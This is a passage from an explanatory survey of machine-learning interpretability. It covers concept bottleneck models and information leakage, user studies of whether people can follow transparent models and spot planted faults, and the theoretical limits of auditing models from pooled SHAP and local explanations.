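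This works as long as nobody changes the value for spurs. The table shows a patient who has spurs but no narrowing. The encoder missed the spurs.

| | Spurs value | Side channel | Inferred narrowing | Predicted severity | True severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | Yes | 4 | 1 |

The correction fixes the model's mistake about spurs but introduces one about narrowing, which counts for more. The squared error rises from 1 to 9. Averaged over all patients, it rises from 0.05 to 0.45, so the harm is 0.40.

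If narrowing is worth b points and the encoder's error rate is p, the harm is (b² − 1) × p. The shortfall from sufficiency depends only on p and is 0.29 bits out of 1 in the example. A smaller p brings the model closer to sufficiency, but a large enough b still raises the harm above any chosen level.

This is less alarming than "arbitrarily large" suggests, because raising b also increases the scale of the output. If spurs and narrowing are each present in half of all patients, independently of each other, the variance of the severity score is (1 + b²)/4. As a share of that variance, the harm is always less than 4p, so it shrinks as the model approaches sufficiency. The damage to a patient whose record needs correcting doesn't shrink, because the correction multiplies the squared error by b². The theorem is also consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's original position, since Espinosa Zarlenga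 never claimed that the two conditions were enough. It gives an example of a label predictor that meets both conditions and still responds badly to a true correction.

### Harm along the way to a full correction

The endpoint penalty trains a model to do well once every concept is correct, but it does not directly constrain the model's performance before then. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a step penalty. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then correct one more and penalise any resulting increase in the loss. This penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the predicted concept values, because otherwise training might reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate.

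The first tests of both penalties used artificial data with five labelled concepts and between 2 and 15 unlabelled ones. With only five labelled concepts, it was possible to check all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. The tests covered 10,500 trained models, which varied in the strength of the penalties and the importance of the unlabelled concepts.

Without either penalty, 84 percent of the correction orders were harmful. The endpoint penalty made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the step penalty reduced the largest harm from a partial correction by up to 99.7 percent. The step penalty alone was less effective against harm from correcting all five. At moderate strengths, the penalties changed the models' accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points.

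Endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders also rose as the output depended more on unlabelled concepts, but the largest partial harm did not.

The second experiment used the bird photographs. Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 in the full dataset and trained three hybrid models on each set. Fifty concepts allow too many combinations to check, so they tested each model on the same 512 random orders. With no penalty, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. The endpoint penalty turned this into a decrease of 0.0019. The table compares the endpoint penalty alone with both penalties together.

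| | Endpoint penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Mean squared error of concept values | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The percentages of harmful orders are high, but the harms are small. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right species. If that probability is 60 percent, a rise of 0.0054 in the loss lowers it to about 59.7 percent, and a rise of 0.0004 lowers it to about 59.98 percent. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point is more than 0.00000001 above its starting level. The 91.2 percent therefore means that about nine in ten orders pass through a point where the model performs slightly worse than it did at the start, not that users would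 notice. These losses are averages over 2,374 test images, so the harm may be much larger for some individual images. The largest harm among 512 orders is also probably not the largest possible.

Correcting everything has an equally small benefit. A decrease of 0.0019 in the loss would raise a probability of 60 percent to about 60.1, after someone had checked 50 features of the bird. The models' concept values contained many errors. Perhaps the label predictor relies mostly on the side channel, or perhaps the concept labels are too noisy for the corrections to help, as Espinosa Zarlenga says of several concepts in the full bird dataset. If the side channel is responsible, the named rows of a breakdown would be a poor guide to why the model chose one species over another.

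Training a model with the endpoint penalty to respond well to corrections also made its concept values, which people would read and might need to correct, less accurate. The accuracy figures do not measure this error. Models trained without penalties had a mean squared error of 0.1410 on their concept values, lower than with either combination in the table.

Verghese and colleagues suspect that partial corrections do harm because they create combinations that were rare or absent in training. A side channel learns to work with the encoder's usual errors, and a correction removes the error without updating the side channel. Something similar can happen without a side channel if someone corrects one concept and leaves related ones alone. The step penalty exposes the model to such combinations but samples them at random. A real user would probably start with the concepts that look most wrong,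 and nobody has tested how well the penalty works for that order.

### Penalising the leakage itself

Other researchers try to prevent information from leaking. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the mutual information between the image and the concept values, and reward values that help predict the output. They added two versions of this penalty to several kinds of concept model. On the bird data, a measure of how much information individual concepts carry about other concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 for jointly trained models.

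To test corrections, they replaced randomly chosen groups of concepts with their true values, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They report that accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group in models with the penalty, but fell partway through in jointly trained models without it. Their figures support this more clearly for animals than for birds. The table compares jointly trained models with and without one version of the penalty.

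| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy before corrections | Average accuracy during corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | No | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Birds | Yes | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| Animals | No | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Animals | Yes | 87.8% | 91.5% |

On the bird data, average accuracy during corrections is lower than accuracy before any corrections, even with the penalty. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they may describe different training runs. If they describe the same models, accuracy must have fallen below its starting point during corrections, and the penalty reduced the harm from corrections without eliminating it.

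Moreau and colleagues penalise a direct measure of task leakage, which is the excess information in a predicted concept divided by the total uncertainty about the output. For the invented X-ray model, this would be 0.50 / 0.81, or 0.62. They also replace the linear label predictor with one that uses a separate curve for each concept and output and adds the results. The second half of their model is therefore additive and still has an exact breakdown.

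In the test, the model had to sort news articles with photographs into sports, music, food and technology. One of its 195 concepts was "athletic performance". Early in training, this concept had noticeably different values for articles about food, music and technology, though there was no reason to expect more athletics in one than another. The values were carrying information about the article's section. Later in training, the differences almost disappeared.

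Moreau and colleagues then corrected concepts in four models, starting with those whose correction had helped most on separate validation data.

| Model | Task leakage | Effect of corrections on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moreau and colleagues' model | 0.005 | Rose consistently |
| Independent training | 0.027 | Rose, levelled off, then fell slightly |
| CT-CBM (side channel used only during training) | 0.377 | Fell |
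| Label-free (joint training with a different concept loss) | 0.388 | Hardly changed |

The two models with little leakage did better, but leakage can't fully explain the results, because CT-CBM and the label-free model leaked almost equally and only one of them lost accuracy. Moreau and colleagues attribute the label-free model's flat result to its poor concept predictions. The gains were also bound to be small, because their own model already classified 97.7 percent of articles correctly.

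Calling these changes corrections is also misleading because the "true" concept values came from other AI models, which scored how similar each article and photograph was to the name of each concept. Replacing a prediction with one of these scores substitutes one model's output for another's, and a person reading the article might disagree with both.

Verghese and colleagues look for the worst case. Galliamov and colleagues instead average over random orders, which can hide a harmful one, and Moreau and colleagues follow a single order that they chose because it was likely to help.

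### Language models with concepts built in

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that their company, Guide Labs, trained. They used software to extract more than 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents and label the training text with them. The concepts range from broad subjects to styles such as a formal tone.

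At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer converts this into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could go there. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are patterns the model learns without labels, and they outnumber the named ones three to one. Because the last layer is linear, each token's score splits in the same way, and the named part splits further into one contribution per concept. If a sports concept has an activation of 0.8 and contributes +2.0 to the score for "goal", halving its activation lowers that score by exactly 1.0, provided the other parts stay fixed.

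The contributions always add up to the score because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so they would add up even if every concept were wrong. The share of a score that comes from concepts is more useful. Madsen and colleagues add the absolute values of the three parts (named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder) and find that the two kinds of concept together account for 87.6 percent of the total. This figure doesn't show how much of a typical score a reader could trace to named concepts alone.

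Madsen and colleagues give two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement requires the contributions to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it, within a stated tolerance ξ:

|observed change in score − predicted change in score| ≤ ξ

A change is a valid test only if the model was trained on changes of that kind. Otherwise, the result may only reflect how the model behaves on unfamiliar input. This is one reason Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked tokens. Someone can mask a word in the prompt to find out how much it matters, because masked words appeared throughout the model's training.

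The two conditions don't rule out leakage. In the first X-ray model, the breakdown predicts the effect of a correction exactly, so agreement holds. Setting the value for spurs to 1 arguably breaks validity, because the encoder never produced a value above 0.9. But a radiologist who set it to 0.9 would stay within the encoder's range and still cause the wrong referral.

Madsen and colleagues separate what a concept does in the model from what its name means to people. For example, a "sports" concept might also encode gender. The concept's contribution can correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, even though the name describes it incompletely. Their full definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires that the concepts be described accurately and account for enough of the output. To discourage leakage, they always replaced the model's predictions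 of the named concepts with the true labels at the start of training, then gradually reduced this to half the time.

Steerling-8B also lets users steer its writing by strengthening or weakening a concept. Steering differs from changing an activation in the breakdown because it adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in several earlier layers, and the later layers transform the result before the model splits it into concepts. The exact contributions therefore do not predict the effect of steering exactly. Near the end of the main training run, Madsen and colleagues found that steering did not work reliably, and they traced this to the absence of steering during training.

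## Experiments on what people can check from a transparent model

The examples so far depend on a reader who does the arithmetic correctly and knows what a fault looks like. Several experiments have tested how well people can follow one calculation from inputs to output, predict how the output responds to a changed input, and notice when the model is wrong. People who are good at following a model are not always good at noticing its mistakes.

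### Working through models by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 online participants to run models themselves. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models used invented data with two to five unnamed inputs, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

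Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding up the results and converting the total to a yes or no. They then had to give the answer for the same case with one input changed. They could see their earlier working but did not get a new worksheet.

| Model | Original case right | Changed case right | Both right |
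|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

With the neural network, participants did better than chance on the original case but not reliably on the changed one. Some could follow the arithmetic but could not tell how a different input would change the output. With the logistic regression, participants needed only one multiplication and one addition to the old total to work out the changed case, yet 38 percent got it wrong.

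These figures partly measure skill at arithmetic. Reading a tree takes only comparisons, while the regression needs multiplication and an exponent, which software would normally handle. Slack and colleagues also had no group that saw only the models' outputs, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the workings helped. Among the trees, accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, which fits Lipton's point that a large tree can be hard to understand.

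A refused loan applicant has a harder task, because they must find a change that would reverse the decision rather than being given one. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants first predicted a neural network's classification of a wine or mushroom from six inputs, then tried to reverse a classification by changing one input. To help them, they had a list of weights, a decision tree or both, each describing a simpler model that imitated the whole network.

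Participants did worse at finding a change than at predicting the output. This is compatible with the equal scores for trees in the 2019 experiment, where participants only had to work out the result of a change the researchers had chosen. Weights helped most with the wines, whose inputs had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms. Trees were harder to use from memory. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results about which format people understand better, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the data and the task.

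### From explained cases to the rule behind them

Both of those experiments gave people a view of a whole model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave participants only explanations of single cases and tested what they could infer about the rest. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with each applicant's predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how far each input raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP. Participants could also load more applications and try out invented ones.

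They then answered eight questions about new applications, such as which of five bands the predicted risk would fall into. The 40 participants who worked with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and 107 online participants averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. This small improvement may not come from the breakdowns, because participants had also seen the predictions and nobody took the test without having seen the explanations.

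The online participants also rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when they first saw the explanations, then fell to 3.64 when they saw their test results. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from psychology for people's tendency to overrate their understanding of complex things until they have to use that understanding.

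The loan model was a random forest of 100 trees, so its interactions may have made the task unusually hard. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule. Each case was a jagged curve, and a simulated AI assigned it to class A if a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak and to class B if that stretch contained a valley. The stretch's position varied between cases and was marked with a coloured highlight. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 cases with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

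The researchers varied how much of the highlight covered the right stretch.

| Share of highlight in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would again give 50 percent. Misplacing 30 percent or more of the highlight clearly reduced accuracy, but the difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. The averages don't show how much participants with perfect highlights varied. Some predicted very well, while others stayed near 50 percent. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of these 51 people named the peaks and valleys. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

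Random bumps in the curves hid some of the peaks and valleys, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 100 percent. But the bumps don't explain why so few participants could name the rule. Every perfect highlight was faithful, and the practice cases and feedback together contained enough information to work it out.

### An apartment with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people correct its errors. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The short version of the model had two inputs:

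price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants could see eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms. Some also saw the model's weights and its calculation for each apartment, while others saw the predicted price but not how it was calculated. A longer version of the model used six more inputs and gave similar predictions.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who had a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. People who saw the short model's workings guessed its predictions best, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistic. People who saw the long model's workings guessed worst, behind even those who saw no workings.

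People who saw the short model's workings did not follow its predictions more closely than people who were given the long model without its workings. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates for ordinary apartments were better than their own.

The model has an obvious weakness, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment. The researchers used this weakness by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the short model's formula prices at $1,516,000. Anyone who saw the calculation could see that bathrooms added more than $1 million. Yet people who saw the workings of either model kept their estimates closer to the predicted price than people who didn't. The published figures imply a gap of about $37,000, or 0.2 standard deviations. This small effect appeared again in the second experiment,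 which scaled prices down to typical US levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. They also suspect people who correctly guessed the model's high price became anchored to it. People who couldn't see the model's workings often assumed it would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a price for the model. This mistake may have kept their own estimates more sensible.

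In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess could not affect the result. Half of them also saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again corrected it less, by about 0.35 standard deviations on each of two unusual apartments. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment and roughly halved for the other, where it was no longer statistically significant.

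Seeing a short model's workings therefore made the model easier to follow, but in three of the four experiments it also made people somewhat worse at correcting the model's large errors. People may also have learned something about the model's overall logic. In a pilot for the third experiment, before seeing the model's predictions for new apartments, people who had seen its workings made estimates that were closer to those predictions. The researchers think these people had learned the model's weights. Knowing the weights would have helped them anticipate the model's predictions, right or wrong, but they would still have had to recognise which ones were wrong.

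### Data scientists and planted faults

One objection to these results is that online participants are not trained auditors. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used an additive model from the software package that provides EBMs, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. All 11 had a short tutorial, breakdowns of single predictions, and plots covering the whole model.

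The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. As with the pneumonia model's age curve, the full plot shows this fault more clearly than a breakdown of one person's prediction. Even with the plot, only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another participant noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense".

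| Planted problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One employer category split under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Participants did better on two broader questions that didn't require them to find a fault in a plot. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work well today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

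Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6 percent accurately described what the score axis meant in a breakdown of one prediction, and another 16.4 percent gave a partly accurate description. For the plots of single inputs across the whole model, the figures were 1.9 and 7.5 percent. People could still use the plots to answer simple questions, such as which input ranked third. The group with the additive model answered more accurately, and with less mental effort, than the group with SHAP. The two groups were reading different models, so the explanation method may not be the only reason for the difference.

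The researchers rearranged the input names for about half of the respondents, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely to mention a specific suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use.

### Training, warnings and better displays

The survey gives some support to the reply about training. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and rated the model as less ready. But both relationships are correlations, and some experienced respondents still accepted the rearranged plots. In later work, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused interpretability tools and trusted them too much.

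The researchers' own work in the apartment study is a better example of what skilled readers can do. They read the regression's weights, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and designed apartments to expose the error. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. They were looking for a weakness and had time to find one, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another. Caruana's team likewise recognised the asthma fault by examining their model's curves. Transparency made both discoveries easier, though it did not help the apartment study's participants.

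*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) recruited seven data scientists who already used additive models at work, which made them closer to trained auditors. They received an eight-minute tutorial on an editing tool and were asked to look for surprising patterns and change the curves. The study evaluated the tool's usability and usefulness, but did not measure how many known faults trained people can find.

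Better displays might help too. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) examines how the appearance of an additive model's curves relates to the mental effort of reading them. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added written explanations to SHAP plots and asked people how well they understood the result. Lay readers' ratings improved most, especially when the text accounted for their background. But these ratings measure perceived understanding, and the loan study showed that such ratings can fall quickly after a test.

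None of these experiments compared a group shown breakdowns of single predictions with a group shown the whole of the same transparent model. Making that comparison with trained readers and faults planted in the model would test the reply more directly than asking crowd workers to price apartments.

The warning about unusual apartments is the best-tested remedy, but it works by directing people to the case that deserves a second look. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could issue such warnings by detecting unusual inputs. Such software would probably flag a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but it would be less likely to expose the fault in the pneumonia model, because a patient with asthma is not unusual.

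## Auditing a model from a collection of explained cases

People who read explanations one at a time miss many faults, but an auditor could collect thousands of explained cases and use software to compare them. Suppose this auditor receives each person's inputs, score and full breakdown, but can't see the model, run it or choose whose cases to see. A regulator could be in this position if a lender had to explain its decisions but could keep its model secret. So could a group of applicants who pooled what the lender told them.

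### What pooled breakdowns reveal

An auditor who knows that the model is linear needs very few cases. One breakdown of the appointment model was enough to work out both weights, because the averages were known and neither input was at its average. An auditor who doesn't know the averages needs two patients who differ on every input. If a 30-day wait contributes 0.5 and a 10-day wait contributes −0.5, the weight is 1.0 / 20 = 0.05 per day, and the average wait must be 30 − 0.5 / 0.05 = 20 days.

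Rounding can spoil such an audit. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a condition with a weight of 2. Everyone else gets a contribution of −0.002 for not having it, which a report with two decimal places would show as 0.00.

In an additive model such as an EBM or a scorecard, each breakdown shows only the segment of each curve that contains the person's value. The auditor learns nothing directly about segments that no case falls into. If a segment holds a share p of the population, the chance that none of n random cases falls into it is (1 − p)^n.

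| Share of people in the segment | Missed by 1,000 cases | Missed by 3,000 cases | Missed by 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a lender had a million applicants, a segment of 0.1 percent would contain about 1,000 of them. If the model had 50 segments of that size, an auditor with 1,000 cases should expect to miss about 18 of the segments.

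Centring makes each curve average zero, so an auditor who has seen all but one of a curve's segments can calculate the missing contribution. Suppose the segments seen add −0.002 to the average, and the missing segment holds 0.1 percent of people. Its contribution must then be 0.002 / 0.001 = +2. But the auditor usually has to estimate how many people fall in each segment, and an error of 0.001 in the −0.002 would change the answer by 1. If two segments are missing, the auditor can calculate only a weighted sum of their contributions.

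Pooled cases can also reveal an interaction, as in the model of fever and confusion. If two people have the same value for an input but get different SHAP contributions for it, either the model is not additive or the lender changed the model or the baseline between the two cases. Matching contributions across all the cases are weaker evidence that the model is additive, because an interaction might affect only a combination of input values that is missing from the sample.

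### When the auditor does not know how complex the model is

The auditor could fill in a segment from one case only by knowing where it began and ended. Günther and colleagues study what happens without that knowledge. They begin with the class of models the auditor considers possible. A prediction for one person rules out every model that would have given a different prediction, and an explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have given a different explanation.

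To decide whether the second step achieved anything, they draw a random sample S of other people and consider every list of outputs that the remaining models could give to S. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

Pr( lists possible after the explanation ⊊ lists possible after the prediction alone ) > 0

where ⊊ means that the first set is strictly smaller than the second and lies inside it. An explanation is uninformative if, with probability 1, every list that was possible before it is still possible after it.

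This definition dates from the version of 30 November 2026. An earlier version compared the Rademacher complexity of the models left at each stage, which measures how well they can fit random labels. Any explanation that reduces Rademacher complexity is also informative under the new definition, but some informative explanations do not reduce it. The new definition therefore classes fewer explanations as uninformative, which makes the negative results stronger.

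| What the auditor knows about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Gradient | Yes |
| Linear, plus smooth wiggles of any tiny height | Gradient | No |
| Constant within each cell of a known grid | SHAP | Yes |
| A tree with at most K levels | SHAP | Yes |
| A tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| Additive, with trees of any depth as shape functions | SHAP | No |

The last row is surprising because SHAP is exact on additive models. Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases.

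Their proof for additive models constructs a different model that fits everything the auditor has seen. Suppose the auditor has breakdowns for 1,000 patients and wants to know the score of another, who waited 30.5 days. Waits can take any value, so no two patients have exactly the same wait. The construction changes only the curve for waiting time. It keeps the curve's values at the 1,000 explained waits, sets the values in a tiny interval around 30.5 to give the new patient the desired score, and adjusts the rest of the curve to restore the old average.

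SHAP's contribution for waiting time is the curve's value minus its average. Neither has changed for the 1,000 patients, so their breakdowns and scores stay the same whatever score the construction gives the new patient. With more intervals, the construction can do the same for any finite number of new patients. The adjustment to the rest of the curve can be tiny. If one patient in a million falls in the new interval and the curve rises by 5 there, its average rises by 0.000005, and lowering the rest of the curve by about that much cancels the rise.

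A limit on depth blocks this construction. A tree with three levels has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different outputs. A sample of people with suitable outputs can account for all eight leaves, which determines the average output across the population. The explanation also determines this average, which equals the prediction minus the sum of the contributions. If the two averages conflict, no tree that fits the explanation can give those outputs.

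### Certainty and probability

An auditor would be very unlikely to come across the model in this proof by chance. The location of its spike depends on which patient the auditor will ask about, and the spike affects one patient in a million. The proof shows that the auditor can't be certain about any particular new patient, but the auditor may still know something about patients in general.

Ordinary sampling is enough to show the difference. The auditor could reconstruct the curves from one batch of breakdowns, fill the gaps by guesswork, and then predict the scores of 1,000 more people chosen at random. If all 1,000 predictions are right, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the reconstruction is wrong for no more than 0.3 percent of the population, because a reconstruction with that error rate would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time (0.997^1,000). This requires a random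 sample and a model that stays the same throughout, but no assumption about the model's complexity. Günther and colleagues leave the extension of their framework to such high-probability arguments for future research.

The result for anchors shows how strict the standard of certainty is. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 5,000", given with its precision, which is the share of people meeting the rule who get the same decision as the person in question. An anchor with 99 percent precision is formally uninformative if the model could be a tree of any depth, because everyone in a finite sample who meets the rule might belong to the exceptional 1 percent. Most people would still find it informative to learn that the lender refuses 99 percent of applicants with incomes below 5,000. An anchor with 100 percent precision is informative in the formal sense too.

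The definition is much more lenient about what counts as informative. An explanation qualifies if it rules out even one list of outputs with any positive probability, so it could qualify without helping anyone predict a new case. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, and the proof for bounded trees relies on a sample that uses all of them.

A limit on how fast a curve can change is more useful and easy to state. Suppose the clinic promises that its waiting-time curve never changes by more than 0.02 per day. If the contribution is 0.5 at 30 days, it must then be between 0.48 and 0.52 at 31 days, and between 0.4 and 0.6 at 35. Günther and colleagues similarly prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius around the case and a limit on how fast the gradient can change within that radius. The recipient of the explanation has to trust this limit, since no finite set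 of cases could prove it.

### Reading a direction from a contribution

An auditor may be less interested in other people's scores than in whether raising an input raises or lowers the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two success rates, one for recognising models whose output rises and one for recognising models whose output falls. For SHAP and similar methods on rich classes of model, they prove that

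success rate on rising models + success rate on falling models ≤ 1

where each rate is for the hardest model of its kind. Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1. The proof rests on the fact that, for any contribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both.

Even in a very simple model, an input's contribution can be negative when raising the input would raise the score. Suppose a model scores a single input x as x² − x. Across the population, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, so the average score is 0.6. A person with x = 1 scores 0, so the contribution of x is −0.6. Yet raising x slightly would raise that person's score. If the score is instead ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the contribution at x = 1 gives the wrong direction about 30 percent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate is between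 25 and 50 percent for a family of models like this one.

A second case can correct the mistake. In the x² − x model, a person with x = 1.1 gets a contribution of −0.49, so an auditor comparing the two people can see that the contribution rises as x goes from 1 to 1.1. This comparison works in any additive model. When inputs interact, the difference between two people's contributions for x may come partly from their other inputs.

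Someone who can run the model can more simply change x and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues used this method to find the right answer in their experiments, making 20 copies of each case with different values of one input. On neural networks trained on real data, SHAP predicted the direction of the change about as well as guessing. They recommend running the model repeatedly whenever the question is specific enough to answer that way.

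### An average contribution of zero

Researchers often average the size of each input's SHAP contributions across cases, ignoring the sign, and then discard inputs with a small average. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even an average of exactly zero does not prove that the model ignores an input.

An invented loan model illustrates the problem. A quarter of applicants have a temporary job, a quarter have a permanent job, and half are unemployed. The table gives the model's score for every combination of its two inputs, including three that never occur.

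| | Temporary contract | Permanent contract | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employed** | 1 | 3 | 2 (never occurs) |
| **Unemployed** | 3 (never occurs) | −3 (never occurs) | 0 |

The average score is 1. For an applicant with a permanent job, SHAP averages the effect of revealing the contract over two orders. If it reveals the contract first and fills in employment at random, the expected score is (3 − 3) / 2 = 0, a change of −1. If it reveals employment first and fills in the contract at random, the expected score is 2, and revealing the contract then raises the score to 3, a change of +1. The average change is therefore zero. The same happens for the other two kinds of applicant, so contract type has a contribution of zero for everyone, although a permanent contract scores 2 points more than a temporary one.

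An auditor who compared individual breakdowns would still notice that being employed contributes +2 for people with permanent contracts but 0 for people with temporary ones. Averaging each input's contributions hides this discrepancy.

The scores for the impossible combinations make the cancellation exact, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce them. But a lender who wanted to hide its use of an input could choose them, since no real applicant would receive one. This trick is impossible in a purely additive model, because a contribution of zero for everyone means that the input's curve is flat at every value that real applicants have.

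Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating SHAP values, which creates rows with combinations of values that no real person has. In the loan model, an eighth of the shuffled rows combine unemployment with a temporary contract, and another eighth combine it with a permanent one. Contract type contributes +2 or −2 in these rows, so the average size of its contribution rises from 0 to 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that an input contributes zero for every combination that shuffling can produce only if the model's output doesn't depend on that input for any combination, real or shuffled.

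They also have a guarantee for small averages. If a model with d inputs gives outputs between 0 and 1, and the average for one input over shuffled rows is at most ε, then some function that does without that input satisfies

mean squared difference from the model < d² × ε

With 10 inputs and an average of 0.001, the bound allows a mean squared difference of up to 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average would have to be far smaller for the bound alone to justify dropping the input. The same guarantee, with an extra error term, holds for Kernel SHAP, regardless of how well it approximates the exact values.

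Shuffling requires running the model on people who don't exist, so an auditor with only a file of real cases can't do it.

Retraining can also make averages unreliable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that retraining can reverse the ranking of correlated inputs by average contribution, and they found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. An auditor who pools a year of cases may be averaging over several versions of the model without knowing it.

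### Checking explanations that may be false

So far the auditor has trusted the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* examines whether an auditor can detect explanations that don't match the model. Its example is a company that screens job applicants with software and has an interest in making its decisions look fair.

The paper defines a local explanation as a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within that region. "The lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 who is aged 20 or under" has this form. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 10 percent, and tries to estimate the explainability loss:

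explainability loss = share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ

Averaging the local losses instead would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs to see decisions about other people in the same region. How many cases this takes depends on the locality λ, which is the share of the population in the smallest region. The paper proves that an auditor needs roughly 1/λ cases. More exactly, if ε is the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor will accept, and the number of cases is at most

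c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

for certain constants c₀ and c₁, then every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. In the other direction, a simple procedure succeeds with a number of cases that also grows as 1/λ. It splits the cases in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first.

If a region holds one person in a million, an auditor with 10,000 cases has about a 1 percent chance of finding anyone else in it. The lender could then give almost any rule for that region with little risk that another case would contradict it.

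Regions can easily become this small when there are many inputs. In the paper's example, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. A linear rule around a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that share is less than one person in a billion.

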